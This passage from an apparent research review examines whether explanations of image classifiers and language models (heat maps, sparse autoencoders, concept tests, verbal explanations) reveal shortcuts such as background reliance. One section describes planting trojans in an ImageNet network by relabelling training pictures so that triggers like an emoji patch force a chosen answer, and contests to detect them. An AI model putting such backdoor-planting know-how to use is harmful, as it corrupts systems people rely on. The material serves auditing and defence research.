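In 2020, more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, but newer encoders still have them. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a new way of training image encoders with captions and compares it with two established ones. With a simple nine-class classifier on top, the new encoder classified 97% of the originals correctly, 91% of Mixed-Same and 80% of Mixed-Rand. All three methods had a gap of 11 or 12 points between the mixed sets. That is slightly smaller than the gap for the older networks trained on nine classes, but no smaller than the gap for most of those trained on ImageNet.

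Training on more pictures doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, had a bigger gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own design finds the object first and then masks the rest of the picture, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

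In another recent study, *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) compared 35 models. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and filled the holes by computer. With 1,000 classes to choose from, six representative models still named the missing object 13% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most like the right one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

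Bersch and colleagues then put new objects into these scenes and asked how accuracy changes as the object and the background become less related. They measured relatedness using the classifiers' own weights. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and two classes count as close if their lists point in similar directions, on average over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of words gave a different curve, so the steady decline depends on what looks similar to a classifier, not on similarity of meaning in general. For a minority of backgrounds, more often indoor and other human scenes than natural ones, objects were easier to recognise when they didn't belong there.

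Averages hide large differences between classes. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same object on plain grey. For twenty classifiers, no background reduced accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 percentage points. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 4 points on cloud backgrounds and 51 on buildings.

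Li also used those twenty classifiers to look for the worst pairing of the eight objects with the eight backgrounds, then tested that pairing on new photographs with other classifiers. To control for the effect of pasting, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. For the remaining 14, accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the worst pairing. Most of the loss came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the loss was too uncertain to pass Li's test.

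The same classes seem to cause trouble for many models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. Classes that depended heavily on background in one version generally did so in the others, though there were exceptions, including one class that lost about 20% in one version and 80% in another. This suggests that the dependence comes mostly from the classes and the training data, and less from the details of a particular network.

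### Counting spurious features

Background swaps can show that a classifier uses the surroundings, but not which part of them it uses or how many of its features depend on them. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) tried to count these features. They started from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images with small changes designed to fool it. In such a network, the units in the last layer before the output tend to respond to things people can recognise.

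For each class, they measured each unit's importance by multiplying its average activity on pictures that the network assigns to the class by its weight in the class's score. A unit with an average activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds an average of 1 to the score. They kept the five most important units. For each unit, five workers looked at the pictures that activated it most, with heat maps, and at copies altered to activate it even more. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as core if at least three chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

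In 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 features to be spurious, or 14%. Singla and Feizi had picked those classes for their especially high or low accuracy, so they were not a random sample. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the count to all 1,000 classes, with five features per class, and found a similar share, 630 of 5,000, or 13%. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

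Singla and Feizi tested whether other networks use these features by adding a little noise to the region that a feature responds to and measuring the loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core region. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

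About one important feature in eight is spurious by this definition, and about one class in three has such a feature among its top five. Both figures are rough. The features come from an adversarially trained network, and Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, so the share may be lower in ordinarily trained ResNets. On the other hand, the method can miss a signal with no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender, because a heat map can't highlight it.

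Singla and Feizi found spurious features at all five ranks, but more at the fourth and fifth. A summary that kept only the top three features for each class would therefore leave out a group with a higher rate of spurious features than the group it kept. This supports the idea that shortcuts are concentrated in what summaries omit, but only weakly, because the ranking stops at five of 2,048 units and goes by contribution to the class score. An SAE selects by reconstruction error, which could give a different order.

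Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on the larger collection. Transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than CNNs, and CLIP was highly susceptible when it classified pictures without further training. CLIP was also the network most like people in the tests of shape, texture and colour, so recognising objects by shape evidently doesn't stop a model from relying on their surroundings.

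### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see water and graffiti, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use patterns too faint for people to notice, which they called non-robust features. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a picture can make a network label a dog as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to every picture in a training set and gave each picture the network's wrong label, so the labels looked false to people. A new network trained on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The faint patterns for "cat" must therefore occur in real photographs of cats.

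Critics replied the same year that this covers only some cases. Preetum Nakkiran constructed small changes that fool a network but teach a new network nothing useful, so at least some of these weaknesses are plain errors. Gabriel Goh found that in one version of the experiment, the changes also contained traces of ordinary, visible features, which accounts for part of the result. The experiment still shows that useful invisible patterns exist, but not how much of a normal classifier's accuracy depends on them.

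The weakness may also arise because a network represents more features than it has units, so their directions overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. If so, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to estimate the number of features per unit. They found that adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard for the size of the network and raised it when the task was easy. Overlap alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the weakness.

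A pattern that is invisible in a picture can still have a large effect on the activations. If it changes a classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat", that effect must be large by the last layer, so an SAE trained there might well reproduce it. But the latent's label would probably miss the pattern, because people label a latent by looking at the pictures that activate it, and here they would see only cats. Salient ImageNet is also likely to miss such patterns, because adversarial training teaches its starting network to ignore them.

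### When context is good evidence

A serious objection to counting all of this as shortcut learning is that context is often informative. Suppose photographs of cows and seals are equally common, and that half of the cow photographs have a hillside in the background but only one in a hundred of the seal photographs does. If the animal is too blurred to make out, a hillside makes "cow" 50 times as likely as "seal", so a classifier that ignored the hillside would make more mistakes.

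Now suppose the animal is in full view and its outline fits a seal 1,000 times better than a cow. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, in favour of the seal. A good classifier can therefore use the background and still recognise a seal on a hillside. A classifier goes wrong when it gives the background too much weight even though the object is clear.

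Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context, and more so when an object is blurry or distorted. Singla and colleagues give the example of a match. The flame is spurious by their definition, but it may be so bright that it hides the matchstick, which makes it the best evidence in the picture. They also found a unit that seems to respond to mountains and is spurious for the classes "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano".

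Removing context lowers accuracy. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs, but some of this loss may come from the cutting and pasting. In Li's tests, where every object was a cut-out and the classifier chose between only eight answers, no background raised accuracy by clearly more than 1 point over plain grey, and even sky behind an aeroplane lowered it by about 5 points.

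Training a network to rely less on context can also make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 17 points on Mixed-Rand but fell on ordinary photographs. This drop may be avoidable. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions during training and penalised sensitivity there. Accuracy rose by 12 points on images with noise outside the core regions and by 0.6 points on ordinary photographs.

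The best evidence that classifiers give context too much weight comes from pictures in which the context is misleading or the object is absent. Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and gathers information from them for its final answer. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the right object, but the final answer was different. A simple rule that reranked the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they studied. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs that contain a class's spurious feature but not the object, and showed that the feature alone can be enough for a classifier to predict the class. That prediction is wrong even if the feature is usually useful context, but the result doesn't tell us how often such pictures occur in practice.

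### Shortcuts that a summary did show

Most of these experiments change the image and observe the model's classification. They show that a model uses a signal, but they don't test whether a summary of the model omits it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of that for SAEs in image classifiers.

The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three vision transformers and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each picture, they built a graph backwards from the class score, keeping at each layer the few latents that most influenced those already in the graph. To keep the graph readable, they averaged each latent over all the patches and left out the details of the attention layers. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the graph begins with latents for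 green, adds round shapes and then round fruit, and ends with a latent for that variety of apple.

Researchers applied the method to seven ImageNet classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had reported as having shortcuts. For each class, they took one picture containing the spurious feature and graphed only the three most influential latents in each layer. The shortcut appeared in all seven graphs. Freight cars, for example, often have graffiti, and their graph had separate latents for graffiti, containers and wheels, all leading to "freight car".

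Removing the spurious latent confirmed that the model used it. After the removal, the class scores were better at separating pictures of the real object from pictures with only the spurious feature. This separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method by Neuhaus and colleagues that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached 0.917. Removing the latent hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (0.849 before and 0.848 after).

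This is good evidence against the idea that readable summaries must miss shortcuts. The table sets it beside the other studies.

| Study | Does the model use the signal? | Is the signal spurious? | Does a summary omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues; Burgert and colleagues | Yes, but they disagree on how much | Usually not, since texture is part of the object | Not tested |
| Xiao and colleagues; Bersch and colleagues; Li | Yes | Depends on the task | Not tested |
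| Singla and Feizi | Yes, from adding noise | Yes, from workers' votes | No, they found it in single units |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Yes, from pictures without the object | Yes | No, they found it in principal components |
| Kim and colleagues, on vision transformers | Yes, from removing latents | Yes, from earlier work | No, in seven classes out of seven |

The last column has no "yes", but the way researchers choose their cases makes one unlikely. Singla and Feizi could count only shortcuts that appeared in a unit. Neuhaus and colleagues found theirs with principal components, which favour high-variance signals that an SAE would also be expected to capture. Kim and colleagues then tested seven of these shortcuts on pictures that contained them, and knew what they were looking for. The result shows that SAEs can capture prominent shortcuts such as graffiti, but we can't infer from it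 how many less prominent ones they miss.

Removing the latent also left much of the problem in place, since the score of 0.904 is only about a third of the way from 0.854 to a perfect 1. The model may still have recognised the graffiti through other latents, or through the part of the activation that the SAE didn't reconstruct. Deleting that part as well as the graffiti latent, on the same pictures, would help to distinguish the two.

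## Planted shortcuts: whether explanations reveal them

Someone checking a new model doesn't know which shortcuts to look for, unlike the researchers who found the graffiti. Researchers can test explanations under these conditions by planting a shortcut. They add a spurious feature to the training data, so they know the right answer, and then see whether an explanation reveals the feature to someone who doesn't know about it.

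### How the test works

Suppose a team adds a small hospital tag to every X-ray in one class, then trains a classifier on the images. The classifier may ignore the tag, so the team first has to confirm that the classifier uses it. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't confirm this, because such data often contain the same correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains.

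The team can instead add the shortcut to pictures of another class. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers paste a patch that goes with dogs onto pictures of ships and check whether the model classifies them as dogs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a similar test to score models in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They take pictures that lack the shortcut and that the model assigns to some other class, then add the shortcut. The score is the fraction of pictures that switch to the class the shortcut goes with. They treat a model as relying on the shortcut if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every shortcut they planted.

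The last step is to produce explanations and check whether they reveal the shortcut. A computer can compare them with an ideal explanation, or people can examine them. These two methods can disagree, because an explanation may contain the shortcut in a form that people don't notice. Both methods also need a model that doesn't use the shortcut for comparison, because a heat map that highlights the hospital tag for every model doesn't show which ones rely on it.

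### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo.

Fifteen methods produced heat maps for this network, which were compared with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although they scored highest in a looser comparison, where every method scored at least 0.78. The looser comparison weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score probably reflects,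 in part, the similarity between the method's own maps. Still, most of the heat maps did mark the background.

People used this information less than one might hope. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The models sorted dog breeds, and one relied on a planted background. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the shortcut. Most testers who saw the shortcut model said the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they had expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model.

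The testers were much firmer about a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A model with a shortcut gives mostly right answers as long as the shortcut is present, so its answers don't reveal the problem.

### When nobody says what to look for

A background that fills most of the picture is an easy case. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted three less obvious shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs.

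Four kinds of heat map marked the tag when it was in the picture. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But they also tended to mark the tag for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. A marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably showed that the model depended on the blur. A map that colours the background could mean that the model uses the blur, but it could equally mean that the model uses the furniture.

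A heat map can't highlight a tag in a picture that has none. To see whether anything else might alert an engineer, the researchers compared the shortcut model's maps with a normal model's maps of the same untagged pictures. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps did look different, then, but the researchers conclude that they don't reveal an unknown shortcut. Any two networks trained separately might differ as much, and nothing in the difference points to a tag.

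The researchers also tried a concept test called TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures, such as X-rays with a tag. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the shortcut model from the normal one.

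Another method ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. When the test picture had the shortcut, the method ranked more training pictures with that shortcut near the top. This worked for all three shortcuts, including the blur. But the user has to choose the right test picture and know what to look for in the results. Otherwise the list mostly shows other pictures of the same class, which is falsely reassuring.

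Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
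| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept test decided against the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who haven't been warned, which seems right if the aim is to reject a bad model. Still, the heat map and the concept test each lowered the unwarned group's median from 4 to 3, while the median stayed at 4 for people who saw only predictions. That drop might be enough to make a careful auditor look further.

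### Triggers in ImageNet

All of these shortcuts accompanied a whole class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted much rarer ones in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They relabeled a small share of the training pictures so that a particular trigger would make the network give an unrelated answer. They planted twelve of these faults, which are called trojans, of three types.

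| Type of trigger | Example | Training pictures changed, per trojan | How often the trigger works | Could people identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji turns any picture into "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% | Yes, with some methods |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene gives "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% | Yes, with some methods |
| Style | Repainting the picture with elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% | No |

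Heat maps did badly here. The researchers gave sixteen methods pictures that contained the patch, which is more help than an auditor could expect, but most struggled to mark it better than an edge detector did. An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture and uses no information about the network.

The other approach searches for an image, or a patch to paste into one, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. It doesn't need a picture that contains the trigger. If the network has learned to label pictures with forks in them as cicadas, the search for "cicada" may turn up something fork-like. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods by showing people ten of the resulting images and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

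*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to do better, in which one entry beat the 49%. The contest also included four natural-feature trojans with secret triggers. The five entries made 20 guesses in total and got 15 right, and two entries identified all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). This is impressive because the entrants had no list of options and these triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time. The entries still failed to identify style triggers.

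Style triggers were at least as common in training as patches, and they worked about as often. They were much stronger than the natural features, so neither rarity nor weakness explains why people failed to find them. It seems to matter more that a style has no outline and spreads over the whole picture, as the blur did over the background. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to show the style or people fail to recognise it.

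One entry does show a summary leaving out a planted signal because other signals were stronger. Its method at first generated the image that scored highest for a class. Its designers found that the ordinary features of the class tended to crowd out subtler ones, such as the trojan, so they changed the search objective, but the problem was still visible in their results.

There are two reasons to expect less success with real shortcuts. First, Casper and colleagues point out that a trojan tends to be an unusually strong association, so it may be much easier to find than an ordinary fault. Second, both contest entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a normal one, and there is no normal network to compare with if a correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, is in everybody's photographs. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes one of these entries, a method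 that converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and measures how sensitive each class is to that direction. For the contest, it ranked words by how much more sensitive the faulty network was than an ordinary ImageNet network.

### A method that names the background

With TextCAVs, someone has to supply the words to test. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to produce them. It trains a small translator network on 14 million captioned pictures to convert a trained image classifier's activations into input for the language model. The classifier and the language model don't change. The language model then generates 1,000 sentences for each picture, and the most frequent words become the explanation.

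The explanations mention backgrounds, which counts against the idea that descriptions in words will always leave them out. For the fish category in Xiao and colleagues' background-swap pictures, "water" was a stronger word than "fish". For birds, "tree" and "branch" were prominent, and the classifier still named kinds of bird when the bird was hidden.

However, the translator learned from captions, and a good caption of a lake mentions the lake, so "water" may appear whether or not the classifier relies on it. In one test, the classifier had to separate waterbirds from landbirds after training on pictures where waterbirds usually appear on water. The word "water" was much stronger than "bird" for waterbirds in the training pictures, but the two were more balanced in the test pictures, where some waterbirds are on land, so the words evidently follow what is in the picture. People also checked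 the explanations, but they were asked only whether the words matched the picture and the predicted class, not whether they could find a shortcut.

The better evidence comes from an attempt to repair the classifier. Taghanaki and colleagues picked out the training pictures of birds for which the top word was not "bird", roughly a quarter of the total. They masked the region the word referred to and trained the classifier further on these pictures. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% for masking at random. An older method that masks all the training pictures without using any words reached 95.2%. The words may have helped to choose the pictures, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because there were only three runs and the original classifier had a standard deviation of 8 points.

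### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

The best-known test of this kind in language models uses SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues introduce a method called SHIFT and test it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

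SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's answers, and keep the influential ones.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these latents, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, with those latents still at zero.

For Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, the first step left 67 latents. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, for example because they promoted words associated with women. The table gives the results on the balanced test data. An answer "matches gender" if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in that column.

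| Pythia-70M | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random latents deleted | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant latents deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers judged 43 of 46 latents irrelevant. Deleting them left the classifier getting only 76% of professions right, but retraining raised this to 95%, the same as training on balanced data. The researchers couldn't do this with single units because they could interpret hardly any of them.

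These results help test whether shortcuts gather in the residual, because SHIFT sets only latents to zero and leaves the residual in place. Gender still perfectly predicted the right answer in the retraining data, so the classifier could have used any trace of gender that remained. It hardly did, with 52% of its answers matching gender afterwards. A weak trace could have survived unused, since the classifier could get the right answers from profession alone. But nearly all of the gender information the classifier had relied on must have been in the explained part, where that information accounted for most of the influential latents.

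The task is very easy, however. Later experiments on Pythia-70M deleted only the ten latents from the SAE at the embedding, where the model looks up each token in a table before taking any context into account. Accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group, nearly as high as when all 55 latents were deleted. Removing pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies, and then training a classifier on the model's early activations, gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group without an SAE.

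Words like "she" are common and have a strong, simple meaning, so they should be among the easiest signals for an SAE to keep. Its success here is little evidence that it would keep rarer or subtler shortcuts. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing it in advance, but they sorted the latents themselves and already knew the shortcut was gender, because they had arranged the data around it.

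### From a method to a benchmark

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes an automated version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal. It trains a deliberately biased classifier, finds the N latents most associated with the spurious property, sets them to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. No person reads explanations of the latents at any step. An SAE that isolates the spurious property more cleanly is supposed to score higher.

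*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests the score on artificial activations built from known features. It compares 35 trained SAEs with an "oracle", a perfect SAE whose latents are the true features. At the usual N of 10, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35. Among the trained SAEs, the score tended to rise with quality, measured by how well their directions matched the true features (rank correlation 0.65). At N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

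The oracle's poor performance may come from deleting a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE would represent a spurious feature with one latent, so deleting ten would remove nine others, some of which the classifier may need. A worse SAE might spread the feature over ten latents. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

The score has problems on a real model too. For two of four SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, it fell as training went on, even at N = 10. At N = 500 it fell for SAEs in general, which would imply stopping their training early. The audit recommends dropping the score.

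A more basic limitation is that the audit could test the score only on features common enough that the SAEs had room for them. Rarer features almost never occurred together with the target, so there were too few examples to train a biased classifier. Even a repaired score would therefore provide little evidence about the rare shortcuts that an SAE is most likely to miss.

### The summary or its reader

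An explanation may fail to reveal a shortcut because it lacks the information or because the reader doesn't recognise it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these two causes by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They added one of three shortcuts to images of simple shapes: a small square, a stripe, or faint noise across the whole image. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested whether it could tell which explanations from the remaining 60 came from networks with the shortcut, where guessing would be right half the time.

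On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time from heat maps alone, for all three shortcuts. It did equally well on pictures from other classes that didn't contain the shortcut, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut themselves. On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time from heat maps, and least often for the noise. Lists of influential training pictures and extracted concepts also let it do better than guessing.

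The paper offers this as a reply to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, and it shows that heat maps can contain far more than people see. It also casts doubt on that study's measure of visual similarity. On simple shapes, a heat map of random noise scored 0.965 for revealing a known shortcut, while a perfect one scored 1. But the classifier had an advantage that no auditor has. It learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they had the shortcut, and every shortcut in the test was one it had already seen, so in that sense the shortcut wasn't unknown. The experiment didn't test whether the classifier would notice a stripe after learning only about squares.

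If the reader is the problem, arranging the same explanations differently should help. One established technique groups the heat maps of many pictures by similarity, so that a repeated strategy appears as a cluster. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar method to sound. It collects the moments in many recordings that a classifier relied on, looks for sounds that recur, and gives these to a person to check. On data with and without planted correlations, the method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising applause by the laughter that came with it.

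Laughter is an ideal case because it is common, starts and stops at definite times, and has a name. Hospital tags, spoons and the word "she" are also common and have names, and these are the shortcuts people found once they had a suitable method and some idea that something was wrong. The heat maps for the bamboo forest contained the answer, but the testers hesitated, so the failure was mostly theirs. But a heat map can't show anyone that the background is blurred, and people looking at generated images didn't recognise the styles either.

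These tests give little support to the idea that shortcuts tend to be in what a summary leaves out, but most planted a shortcut strong enough to change nearly every answer and simple enough for the researchers to think of. The natural-feature triggers are the main exception, but the people whose searches succeeded already knew that a fault existed. None of the tests planted a weak or rare shortcut in a language model and then looked for it in an SAE's residual.

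## Explanations written in words: what they keep and what they lose

Explanations in words can describe a blurred background, which a coloured patch on a heat map can't show. In principle, they could therefore reveal shortcuts that other summaries miss. But a few sentences are far shorter than the computation they describe, and they can also be false.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The shortest explanations in words are labels for single units or latents, usually based on their strongest examples (the inputs that activate them most). Such a label can fit all of these examples and still leave out most of what the latent does. Suppose a latent in an image classifier has an activity of 10 on 1,000 photographs of cows and 1 on 50,000 photographs of empty meadows. The ten strongest examples all show cows, so the label will be "cow". But the activity adds up to 10,000 on cows and 50,000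 on meadows. If later layers respond in proportion, most of the latent's total effect comes from pictures the label doesn't cover.

The examples that activate a latent most strongly also can't show which cases it misses. The latent for words starting with S was off for "short", which nobody would discover from a list of words that turn it on.

Even a clear pattern among a unit's strongest examples may mean little, because it can change with the texts searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model from Google. For each of 25 units in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each collection that produced the highest values. Unit 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from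 novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random selections. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 units, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything in particular. The 80% figure is therefore not good evidence that single units represent something.

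Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the way BERT arranges its activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Some regularities carried over from one collection to another. Within a single collection, a word became steadily more or less common along a unit's range for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs. For 7% of the pairs, this happened in both the novels and the question-answering passages from Wikipedia.

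Researchers often test a label by how well it predicts the unit's activity on new text. The OpenAI researchers who first automated this test warned that it can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that merely accompanies it, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats the warning. On ordinary photographs, for example, the label "cow" would score well for a unit that responds to grass, because cows are often photographed on grass.

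### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels for individual latents, because it describes each activation afresh. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, from copies of the model they want to explain. The training then goes as follows:

1. Cut many pieces of text off at random points, and record the model's activation at the last token of each. The activation usually comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
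2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read each piece and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item has to describe the very end of the text. Claude sees only the text, not the activation.
3. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
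4. Put a new activation into a fixed prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and let the verbalizer write several explanations.
5. Let the reconstructor turn each explanation back into an activation, and measure its squared distance from the original.
6. Adjust the verbalizer to make the explanations with the smallest errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error. Then return to step 4.

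The FVE of the paper's NLAs ends up between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the explanation doesn't have to convey its original length. When the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance between the two is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The reward therefore depends only on direction, not on whether the explanation is true.

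In later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the experimenters asked Claude for warm-start summaries that were deliberately false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. By the end of training, a judge rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims about the text as true, compared with 7.6% for the second. In another run, the experimenters added the same irrelevant sentence to every summary, and training removed it from all the explanations within 100 rounds. A sentence that never changes takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information. Training therefore seems much better at removing useless words than false ones.

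### False statements

Omissions and false statements are separate faults. If a text is about a cow on a beach, "a text about a cow" omits the beach, while "a cow in a meadow" omits the beach and adds a false detail. Researchers can measure false statements by checking an explanation's claims against the text. To measure omissions, they have to start with something they know, or at least expect, the activation to contain and check whether the explanation mentions it.

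Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims in the explanations from their NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 against the text. About 64% of general claims about the theme were true, compared with about 28% of claims that named a person or thing and about 24% of claims that gave a detail such as a quotation. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

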